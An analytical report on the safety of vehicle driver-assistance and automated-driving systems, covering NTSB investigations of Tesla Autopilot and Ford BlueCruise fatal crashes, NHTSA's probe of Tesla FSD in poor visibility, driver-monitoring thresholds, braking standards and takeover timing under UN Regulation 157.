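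The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways with entry and exit ramps. US-27A was not such a road, and the car could have established that from the satellite positioning and commercial map data it used to identify roads. Tesla therefore had most of what it needed to enforce the restriction, but it used the data only to cap Autopilot's speed and left the system on. On the undivided road that the driver took first, Autopilot would go no more than 5 mph over the speed limit. On US-27A, which the software classed as "preferred",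 it would go up to 90 mph (145 km/h).

The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers of Level 2 cars add safeguards to keep each system within the conditions it was designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the manufacturers had done so.

The Mountain View crash was different because it happened on US-101, the kind of road Tesla intended Autopilot for. Autopilot steered a Model X into the wedge of road between the main lanes and an exit lane that split off to the left. The car then sped up and hit a barrier that an earlier crash had damaged. It went on to hit two other cars and caught fire, and the driver died in hospital.

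In report HAR-20/01, the NTSB concluded that the crash happened because Autopilot steered wrongly due to its limitations and the driver, who was distracted and relied too much on the system, did not respond. It found that Tesla's weak monitoring of his attention contributed. The NTSB also listed risk assessment for the operational design domain as a safety issue. It repeated its 2017 recommendation on restricting use and asked NHTSA to evaluate whether driving with Autopilot outside its domain posed an unreasonable risk.

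The Delray Beach crash closely resembled the one at Williston. A lorry pulled across the highway in front of a Model 3 whose driver had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, and the car again passed under the trailer. In its brief on the crash, HAB-20/01, the NTSB again blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also found that Tesla had contributed by not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA by not developing a method of checking such limits. The NTSB had recommended both steps eighteen months before the crash.

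A limit by road type would have kept Autopilot off at Williston and Delray Beach. It might not have saved either driver, since both lorries would still have pulled out, but someone steering by hand would probably have been looking ahead. The same limit would have changed nothing at Mountain View. Preventing that crash called for a more specific condition, such as a clear path between two detected lane lines, or a map that marked the fork and a system that slowed or returned control to the driver before reaching it.

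### What Tesla and NHTSA replied

When the NTSB issued its recommendations in September 2017, Tesla said it would evaluate them and keep telling customers that Autopilot was not fully self-driving, according to Fortune (2017). By then the company had changed the software so that the timing of alerts to drivers with no hands on the wheel depended on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. Tesla later told the NTSB that design-domain limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where using them is acceptable.

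NHTSA had already closed its own investigation of the Williston crash after finding no defect in the design of Tesla's crash-avoidance systems. Its 2016 policy on automated vehicles applied operational design domains mainly to Levels 3 to 5. The NTSB argued that Level 2 systems need such limits just as much because they can handle fewer situations. NHTSA did not develop the verification method, but its subsequent investigation of Autopilot led to a 2023 recall, which a later section assesses.

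### When the car does not know that it cannot see

The fog calculation depends on the detection distance, *d*, and the car has to estimate *d* with the same sensors the fog has impaired. When a camera detects no vehicle ahead, the road may be empty, or a bank of dust may be hiding a lorry. The software's process model can show a clear lane in both cases.

Software can detect a poor view by checking for overexposed areas in the image, or for lane lines that fade out sooner than they should. It can also compare the camera with radar, which works much better through fog and dust. None of these checks catches every case, since thin dust can hide a grey car at 100 metres while the nearest lane lines stay sharp. A cautious design therefore requires positive evidence that the sensors can detect objects far enough ahead, and makes the car slow down when that evidence is missing. The drawback is that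 the car will sometimes slow down for harmless haze.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses cameras alone. In mid-2021, when Tesla began dropping radar, it introduced software that detects when the cameras' view has degraded and warns the driver. NHTSA has been investigating that software since October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation began with four reported crashes and covered about 2.4 million cars.

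On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency is examining six more incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

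Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have realised that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A driver who is looking at the road, as the rules require, can easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen, though Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, such as too many false alarms.

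NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It asks how long the system takes, after an obstruction first appears, to recognize it, to issue an alert and to switch off. Those answers would supply much of the data for the fog calculation, and without them nobody outside Tesla can work out a safe speed for these cars.

Tesla has said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of vision from glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results. The technique might well help when bright light overwhelms the image, but it cannot recover detail lost when fog or dust blocks light before it reaches the lens.

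Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. Condon's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) noted that the upgrade raises the possibility of a recall of all 3.2 million vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in October, described the engineering analysis but reported no outcome, and by early December NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor a closure. Meanwhile, according to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, Tesla has begun releasing version 15 of FSD, which it says adapts its speed better to bad weather, though no test results support that claim so far.

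NHTSA has alleged a defect but has not yet found one. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in fog or glare, or how often people driving by hand crash in the same conditions. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. For finding a control gap, though, the timing of the alerts matters more than the rate, because a driver warned immediately before impact is responsible for responding but has no time to do so.

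### Hard limits or the driver's judgement

Tesla's position has some logic. A Level 2 driver must watch the road anyway, and can see roadworks, flooding or a crowd leaving a stadium that no map contains. A geofence, a boundary on a digital map beyond which the system will not run, depends on the map's accuracy. Hard limits also take the system away from drivers it might help, such as a tired person on a rural road without a central barrier. A limit that mistakenly switches the system off mid-bend creates a new hazard. Tesla has repeatedly said that its system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times (Fortune, 2024).

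Drivers need to know a system's limits to respect them. The NTSB counted 16 warnings and four cautions in the driver-assistance pages of Tesla's 2016 manual, but public statements can contradict such warnings. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* also argues that manufacturers often overstate what their systems can do. Experience misleads drivers too, because they see no reason to stop using a system on roads it wasn't designed for when it has worked there for months.

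The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, argued in 2016 that automated systems should "self-enforce" their design domain rather than rely on users. The NTSB agreed, concluding that the risk of misuse remains as long as systems do not restrict themselves to that domain. The case for such limits rests on a few crashes and on reasoning about how people behave, not on a comparison of crash rates with and without them. The lack of data on how much people drive with automation on was one of the safety issues at Williston.

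The case for a hard limit on road type is much stronger than the case against it. The car can check the road type before the system switches on, using little more than a map and satellite positioning, and a wrong refusal leaves a human driving an ordinary car. Speed limits are similar, and a later section describes how Ford's BlueCruise allowed speeds above them. Weather suits a gradual response better, because visibility changes gradually and a sudden refusal at speed can be dangerous. Maps and sensors will often miss temporary hazards such as roadworks, so the driver's judgement is still needed for those.

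A car can combine the two by letting the driver tighten a limit but never loosen it. The driver could switch the system off on a motorway that looked unsafe, but could not switch it on at a crossroads or raise the speed in fog above the limit in the table. This would sometimes irritate drivers, but anyone who wanted to go faster could still turn the automation off and drive by hand, leaving no doubt about who was in control.

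## Keeping the driver watching, and braking when the driver does not

Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, restricts the roads it can be used on, much as the NTSB wanted Tesla to do. Drivers can let go of the wheel only in "Blue Zones", stretches of motorway that Ford has approved and for which the car carries a detailed map. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on such roads, and three people died.

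BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, so both drivers had to watch the road throughout. Each car had a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic emergency braking in case the driver did not react. Yet neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), report HIR-26-02, gives the fullest account of both crashes.

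### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

Automation complacency, which the NTSB also found at Tempe, grows as the automation's mistakes become rarer, because looking away then seldom has a cost.

Rarity alone makes hazards harder to see. In a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), people watched short driving clips, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. In an earlier study, half of the clips contained a hazard, and people could usually spot it after less than half a second of footage.

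Looking away also slows the response after the driver looks back. Horrey and Wickens (2007) had people drive a simulator by hand and occasionally created a hazard just as they looked up from a task inside the car. Drivers had about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances at the task shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average, and some crashed.

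Neither experiment involved automation, so they explain only part of the problem. The NTSB cites several studies on real roads in which drivers using Level 2 systems handled phones and screens more, and looked away for longer, than when driving by hand. In a 2024 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), owners of three makes of car said such activities were safer with the system on. Depending on the make, between 12 and 52 percent were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

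### What the sensors measure

Carmakers have three main ways to check on the driver, and all of them infer attention from something else.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | The force with which the driver turns the wheel | Where the driver is looking; a hand resting too lightly to turn the wheel |
| Head pose | The direction of the face | Eyes that look down while the head stays still |
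| Gaze | The direction of the eyes | Objects between the eyes and the road; whether the driver has understood the scene |

A torque sensor in the steering system detects small twists of the wheel. It is cheap, and most cars with power steering already have one. When BlueCruise requires hands on the wheel, it shows its first warning after 15 seconds without any torque. Torque is a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. A system that relies on it can also warn a driver who is holding the wheel properly on a straight road, because the car needs no steering correction there.

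Head-pose tracking uses a camera facing the driver. Software finds features such as the eyes, nose and chin, and uses their positions to work out which way the head is turned. It can work when sunglasses hide the eyes, but it may miss a quick look down at the lap because the head may barely move.

Gaze tracking uses an infrared lamp to light the face so that the camera also works at night. Software locates the pupils, and often the lamp's reflection on the eye, then uses these and the head's position to calculate the driver's line of sight. It then checks which part of the cabin that line passes through. Ford's system tracks both head and eyes, and counts only the windscreen as an attentive zone. The line of sight it calculates can be off by as much as 4.1 degrees, or about 7 cm at the lower edge of the windscreen.

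Even a perfect gaze tracker would measure only where the driver's eyes point. A driver can see an obstacle and still expect the car to deal with it, as Victor and colleagues found in 2018 with drivers who had their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel. Ford's camera system also isn't designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature monitors the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it is unavailable when BlueCruise is steering.

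Some drivers deliberately defeat monitoring. IIHS now tests how well systems resist this, which is sensible because a system that works only on cooperative drivers will miss some of those who most need it.

### San Antonio: four seconds out of five

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. Investigators could not establish why, although its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the state's legal limit. The Ford hit the Honda from behind, and the Honda's driver died.

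The road was straight, dry and lit. A driver approaching the Honda could have seen it from about 400 metres away, a distance the Ford would cover in 12 seconds at its speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Another driver had approached the Honda shortly before and changed lane in time.

The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. The monitoring system sounded a chime and showed a warning 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact. Each alert meant he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds. The in-car recorder captured his glances during the last five seconds before impact. The distances in this table assume a steady 33 m/s.

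| Seconds before impact | Distance from the Honda | Where the driver looked |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 165 to 119 m | Centre screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 119 to 106 m | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 106 to 53 m | Centre screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 53 to 40 m | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 40 to 7 m | Centre screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | 7 to 0 m | Road |

His glances at the road therefore added up to one second, although one passage of the report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds. Throughout this period, the software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

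BlueCruise gave its first alert after a driver had looked away for five seconds, but looking at the road for 0.2 seconds normally restarted the count. A driver could therefore spend 4.8 of every 5 seconds looking at a screen and never get an alert.

The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly too high, because most of the glance that triggered the first alert came before those 30 seconds. The recorded alerts and glances account for about 10 to 13 seconds, though he may have looked away at other times too. By either figure, he was barely supervising the car.

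### Could he have stopped?

Suppose the driver had kept his eyes on the road after first looking up 3.6 seconds before impact. At 33 m/s, the car was about 119 metres from the Honda. If he took 1.5 seconds to react, it would have covered 49.5 metres before the brakes took effect, leaving 69.3 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² over that distance gives an impact speed of:

*v* = √(33² − 2 × 7 × 69.3) ≈ 11 m/s

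The car would still have hit the Honda, but at about 39 km/h instead of 120. He would have had to look up only about 0.3 seconds earlier to stop in time.

| Driver looks up and keeps watching | Impact speed if he reacts in 1.5 s | Impact speed if he reacts in 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 s before impact | 116 km/h | 119 km/h |
| 3.6 s before impact | 39 km/h | 67 km/h |
| 3.9 s before impact | Stops | 52 km/h |
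| 4.4 s before impact | Stops | Stops |
| 8 s before impact | Stops with 137 m to spare | Stops with 120 m to spare |

The two reaction times match the averages in the simulator study. The calculation also assumes a level road, a steady speed until braking begins, brakes that reach full force at once, and no steering. A deceleration of 7 m/s² is a conservative estimate for a dry road. At 9.8 m/s², which the NTSB uses in its braking calculation, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds could have looked up at 3.6 seconds and stopped. A driver who steered into another lane might have avoided the Honda after looking up even later.

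The last row matters most for the design of alerts. The second chime came early enough, when the car was about 264 metres from the Honda and needed only 127 metres to stop. The driver presumably looked up, since there is no record of a stronger warning, but he was soon looking at the screen again.

An alert after three seconds instead of five would have sounded at least two seconds earlier, when the car was 66 metres further back. That would help a driver who looked up and then kept watching. A longer compulsory look at the road would probably have helped this driver more. Watching the lit, straight road for two uninterrupted seconds would have given him a good chance of noticing that the Honda was getting closer unusually fast.

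### Philadelphia: eyes forward, phone in hand

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph (117 km/h). Roadworks had cut the limit from 55 to 45 mph (72 km/h). A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the drivers of both stopped cars, one of whom was standing in the road while the other was getting out of his car.

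The NTSB estimates from a hospital test that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, above the legal limit of 0.08. Another test found the active ingredient of cannabis. She had received one distraction alert 26 seconds before impact.

For the last five seconds before impact, the monitoring system recorded her eyes as on the road, with high confidence. But a picture its camera took two seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark, straight-edged object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators thought it was probably a phone. They never obtained her phone, and her phone records show no call or text at that moment, though they would not show whether she was using an app.

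To test whether the system could have missed a phone there, investigators recreated her position with a man of similar height in another 2022 Mach-E. He looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, first horizontally and then vertically. Both times the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so its view does not include the space between the wheel and the road. The test was small, with one man in a parked car, but it shows that the error can happen.

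The car's speed removed most of the time the driver had left to notice the danger. Given the road's curve and crest, the driver could see the Elantra from at least 160 metres away when no traffic was in the way. Under the same assumptions as before, a car at 72 mph needs about 122 metres to react and stop, so the driver would have had just over one second to notice the danger. At 45 mph the car needs 59 metres, which would have left five seconds.

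A third car had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before, and may have hidden them for part of that time. The recorder kept only two seconds of data on the traffic ahead, which is too little to tell whether it did. The NTSB still concluded that an attentive driver traveling at the speed limit would probably have had time to start avoiding the stopped vehicles.

Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control adjusts the car's speed to the speed limit. Drivers could use BlueCruise without it, and those who turned it on could still set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. Even with the feature on and the correct limit detected, the car could have been doing 65 mph through the roadworks.

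The NTSB infers that the feature was off, because the Ford was going faster than that. This assumes the camera had read the 45 mph signs. The map still listed 55 mph, and if the car had relied on the map, the feature would have allowed 75 mph. The car did not record which limit it had detected or whether the feature was on.

### Why neither car braked

Ford did not design adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, to brake for these vehicles. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), it ignored any vehicle that its sensors had not detected moving. The owner's manual did not mention this. Hands-free BlueCruise worked up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph drivers could take their hands off the wheel even though the cruise control would not brake for such vehicles.

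The generic car in the earlier hazard analysis had a similar rule, also because bridges and signs produce radar echoes like those of a stopped car. Radar picks out a moving car by its speed, but a stopped car approaches at the same speed as the fixed objects around it. From far away, the radar may not be able to determine whether the echo comes from an object in the lane.

Emergency braking is a separate system, and according to the manual it worked for stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. It combined camera and radar data, rated its confidence in each detection from 0 to 5, and braked only at 5. In Philadelphia, the system first registered the stopped Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0. The camera never identified a threat. Full braking at that moment would have reduced the impact speed only to a little under 100 km/h. The separate collision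 warning, which requires less certainty, triggered in the last 0.2 seconds, and the driver may not have received it.

In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved nothing from the crash. Other data show that emergency braking was on but the car never commanded it. Investigators therefore know that the car did not respond to the Honda, but not whether the sensors failed to detect it or the software disregarded the detection.

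Independent tests at the time would not have exposed the weakness. The US government's rating programme and IIHS tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, tested it at up to 80 km/h (about 50 mph). The Mach-E did well in all three. The NTSB reasonably concludes that the car's braking system would have been more likely to help at 45 mph than at 72 mph.

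### The American braking rule

In May 2024 NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and other light vehicles. As of the NTSB's March 2026 report, most vehicles had to comply by 1 September 2029. NHTSA had already rejected a petition to reconsider the rule but had made minor technical changes to it.

A car that meets the standard must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stopped one, at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), day or night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed.

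Both Fords were in that upper range. The NTSB calculates that a car just able to stop from 62 mph must start braking about 45 metres before the obstacle. If the San Antonio car had braked equally hard from the same distance, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph (63 km/h). According to a study the NTSB cites, this would have cut the risk of a serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. However, a car could comply even if it started braking much closer to the obstacle.

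The case for a stricter rule is that automatic braking does not depend on the driver. Euro NCAP has also made its tests more demanding, and now tests how adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h. The difficulty is again that a system that brakes more readily also tends to brake needlessly more often.

### What the NTSB recommended, and Ford's explanation

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who relied too much on the automation and failed to respond. It listed the San Antonio car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to tie its speed control properly to BlueCruise.

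Its six new recommendations go to three organisations:

- **Ford** should make its monitoring count repeated short glances, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone, and time its alerts to keep eyes-off-road periods short. BlueCruise should work only with emergency braking on, and with tighter limits on speeding.
- **NHTSA** should require similar monitoring in every new car with Level 2 capability. It should also require these cars to record what their assistance systems were doing in a crash, and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
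- **The Department of Transportation** should write guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the systems can handle.

The recommendations about reporting address a gap in how the manufacturer learns of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Its cars sent the company plenty of data about BlueCruise, but not whether the airbags had deployed.

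Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 Level 2 incidents to NHTSA and Tesla reported 2,439. Much of the difference probably comes from Tesla's better crash detection, so the totals can't show whose system is safer.

During the investigation, Ford said its cruise control ignores stationary objects at high speed because false detections become more likely at long range and sudden braking endangers other traffic. It said it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stopped car with enough confidence to brake for it at such speeds in the dark. It also said its approach to false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry.

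This is a fair account of the sensors' limits, but it strengthens the case against the rest of the design. If Ford did not expect the car to brake in these conditions, the driver was the only safeguard. Yet Ford let the driver look away for five seconds at a time, and a glance back restarted the timer. Until better sensors were available, Ford could have capped hands-free driving at 65 mph, the speed above which cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles.

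The NTSB praises Ford for limiting BlueCruise to certain types of road and for monitoring drivers with a camera instead of steering torque alone. Both IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. The recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, but the rule that let a 0.2-second glance restart the timer looks like a software setting, which Ford might be able to change in cars already on the road.

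### Choosing when to warn and what to do next

Euro NCAP's protocol of October 2025 shows how different the settings could be. Its requirements apply to cars seeking a top safety rating.

| | BlueCruise in the 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP protocol |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 s in total within 30 s |
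| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Recorded as looking at the road | Must be detected |

A designer can test an alert threshold by calculating how far the car travels between the driver looking away and the car stopping. Suppose the driver responds to the first alert in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 33 m/s, the car travels about 292 metres with a five-second threshold and 226 metres with a three-second one. Slowing to 25 m/s (90 km/h) while keeping the five-second threshold reduces the distance to 207 metres. Reducing the speed helps more here than warning earlier, and doing both would help most.

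The threshold can also vary with the situation, though BlueCruise's did not. Five seconds might be tolerable in slow traffic but far too long in roadworks at night.

After the first alert, the warnings should become harder to ignore. BlueCruise first showed a message on the instrument display. It chimed at the same time if the driver was looking anywhere else, or three seconds later if the driver was looking at the display and did not look up. It then gave a continuous sound and a signal the driver could feel. If the driver still did not respond, the car braked to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it could not detect the lane lines. This sequence suits a driver who has fallen ill or stopped responding altogether, but it did not work on the San Antonio driver because each brief look at the road restarted it.

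A lockout addresses repeated inattention by preventing the driver from switching the system back on for the rest of the trip after a set number of alerts. In San Antonio, the driver received two alerts within 21 seconds and could still use hands-free mode. But switching the system off at the second alert would have left the car travelling at 120 km/h with a distracted driver and no hands on the wheel. A safer lockout would slow the car until the driver took the wheel and watched the road, and then withdraw the feature. Even this lockout could backfire if the driver kept using the screen while steering by hand. Emergency braking should stay on during any lockout.

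UN Regulation No. 171, adopted in 2024, applies to driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if the driver isn't, and stop if the driver still doesn't respond. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and the NTSB found no comprehensive federal guidelines there for Level 2 systems.

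The design choices are harder to oversee when the company making them did not build the car. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot, driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai that owners add to their cars. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, but for a hazard analysis, such software adds a controller that the carmaker never planned for. An assessor would need to know which company's system monitors the driver, whether the car's own emergency braking still works (the factory braking was off in Uber's car at Tempe), and who learns about a crash.

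### Whether monitoring changes what drivers do

Alerts work, at least briefly. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, BlueCruise twice told the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and both times he did so within two seconds. But the effect may not last. In a 2025 study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 70 mph. Drivers who get so many warnings may be using them as reminders of when to touch the wheel.

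Monitoring can also lead drivers to avoid the alerts instead of watching the road. The NTSB thinks the Philadelphia driver probably held her phone where she did to prevent further alerts. The evidence for this is thin and consists mainly of one earlier alert and one photograph.

There is still little evidence about how these systems affect crash rates. An IIHS study compared Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019 with and without Level 2 systems and found no reduction in crash rates beyond what warnings and emergency braking already achieved. Because the cars were older, the study provides little evidence about newer cameras. The NTSB cites no comparison of crash rates with and without camera monitoring. It bases its case for stricter monitoring on crash investigations and studies of where drivers look. These are good evidence of a problem but weaker evidence that a particular alert will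 solve it.

The main argument against shortening every threshold is that it would cause more false alarms. Ford's software treats the side windows as off the road, so a driver who watches merging traffic for long enough will get an alert for doing something sensible. Drivers who hear many needless chimes have less reason to respond to the next one and more reason to look for a way around the system. A manufacturer should therefore measure and publish how often its alerts interrupt attentive drivers, as well as how often they catch distracted ones.

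Designers can also give the driver more to do. Some systems let the driver steer alongside the automation and hold the car less precisely in the centre of its lane. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that this keeps drivers more engaged, partly because they can feel that the automation is imperfect. In an IIHS field trial, by contrast, newer systems that steered for longer without interruption led drivers to spend considerably more time on things other than driving. Shared steering gives up some of the comfort that sells these systems, and it works only when drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

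## Handing control back to the driver in time

The driver of a Level 3 car may be watching a film on the car's screen when the system reaches its limits, so safety depends on the takeover request coming early enough. The warning time needed depends on what the driver has to do after the request.

### From the signal to stable control

A driver who is reading when the takeover request sounds has to notice it, look up, understand the scene, decide what to do, act, and regain stable control of the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers and gives evidence on the first five stages. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* covers the last.

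| Stage | What researchers can observe | What they have found |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | First reaction to a sound, light or vibration | Drowsiness slows the senses as well as movement |
| Look up | Direction of the eyes | Absorbing tasks delay the whole takeover |
| Understand the scene | What the driver knows about the traffic | Drivers given 7 seconds still know little |
| Decide | Choice of braking, steering or both | Drivers under time pressure tend to overreact |
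| Act | Movement of the wheel and pedals | Average times differ greatly between studies |
| Regain stable control | Steadiness of speed and lane position | Some drivers brake and can do nothing more |

Understanding and deciding are the hardest stages to time because they happen in the driver's head. Most published figures measure the time from the request to a visible action, but researchers disagree about which action to use. Some use the point when the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands on the wheel. Others use the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal more than 10 percent of its travel.

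The choice of measure matters because, in two of the studies that Liang and colleagues cite, the time drivers took to get their hands back on the wheel hardly changed from one situation to another, so the movement may be largely a reflex. A driver can therefore grab the wheel just as quickly without knowing what is ahead, and a car that treats hands on the wheel as a completed takeover will hand control to that driver. The stricter measure is better, but it still detects only a physical action, so a startled jerk of the wheel would pass it.

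### How long drivers take

The most quoted range for takeover time comes from a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, which Calvert and colleagues cite in their 2023 chapter as showing that it can vary from 2 to 26 seconds. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* points out that the drivers in that study received a request with no time limit. The 26 seconds therefore show how long somebody may take when nothing is pressing, which is useful for planning a motorway exit but little help in predicting takeover times in an emergency.

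Drivers generally respond faster when a collision threatens. One analysis in the review covers 520 cases from the literature, both urgent and non-urgent. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Another analysis covers 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

A car designed around the average response time of 2.72 seconds would give many drivers too little time, because some take much longer than average. Response speed is also a poor sign of takeover quality, because people given very little time respond quickly and then drive badly. Researchers have often tested a warning of 7 seconds, which the review classes as highly urgent if a collision would otherwise follow. One of the studies it cites found that 7 seconds may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

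Liang and colleagues split the time a car should allow into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first input to steady the car and avoid the hazard. The studies in the review recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the takeover times, which average 2.65 seconds, leaves an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. This figure is rough because it comes from a few studies and the reviewers had to read some of the times off graphs. But it suggests that most of the time a driver needs comes after the first input, when most researchers stop timing.

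A takeover request can come too early, since a driver who gets one long before anything happens may take it for a false alarm. But older people in one study preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15. The reviewers therefore favour an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer. That could work well for a motorway exit, because its location is known in advance. It can't help with a hazard that the sensors have only just detected, because the distance to the hazard then limits the time available, and the car can gain more only by slowing down.

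In some situations, no takeover request is enough. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites two studies in which drivers could hardly ever have regained stable control. The researchers who ran them recommended that the car stop without asking the driver to take over.

### UN Regulation 157, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, is the main international rule for Level 3 cars. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The first version capped the speed at 60 km/h. The version described here, from January 2023, allows 130 km/h, and a later supplement listed by GlobalAutoRegs revises the lane-change rules. The system may run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

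While the system is driving, it must keep checking that the driver is belted, in the seat and available to take over. A request then goes through these steps:

1. **The car recognises a reason to hand over.** A planned event is one it knows about in advance, such as the driver's exit. An unplanned event is one it can't know about but should expect sooner or later, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling off a lorry.
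2. **The car issues the request.** For a planned event, it must do so early enough to stop before reaching the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event or a fault, it must do so on detection. The request combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and the car's own screens stop showing films or games.
3. **The car keeps driving.** It may slow down, but may not stop unless the situation requires it.
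4. **The warning escalates after 4 seconds at the latest**, and must then include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
5. **After at least 10 seconds without a response, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre.** It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe fault it may begin at once.

The driver can still take over during the last step. If the driver doesn't, the car should stop in the safest place it can reach. A system approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there.

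The emergency manoeuvre is separate from these procedures. The car starts it without waiting for the driver when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision. The car must then brake as hard as necessary, up to its full ability, and may also swerve. If the driver tries to switch the system off during the manoeuvre, the car may delay the switch-off until the danger has passed.

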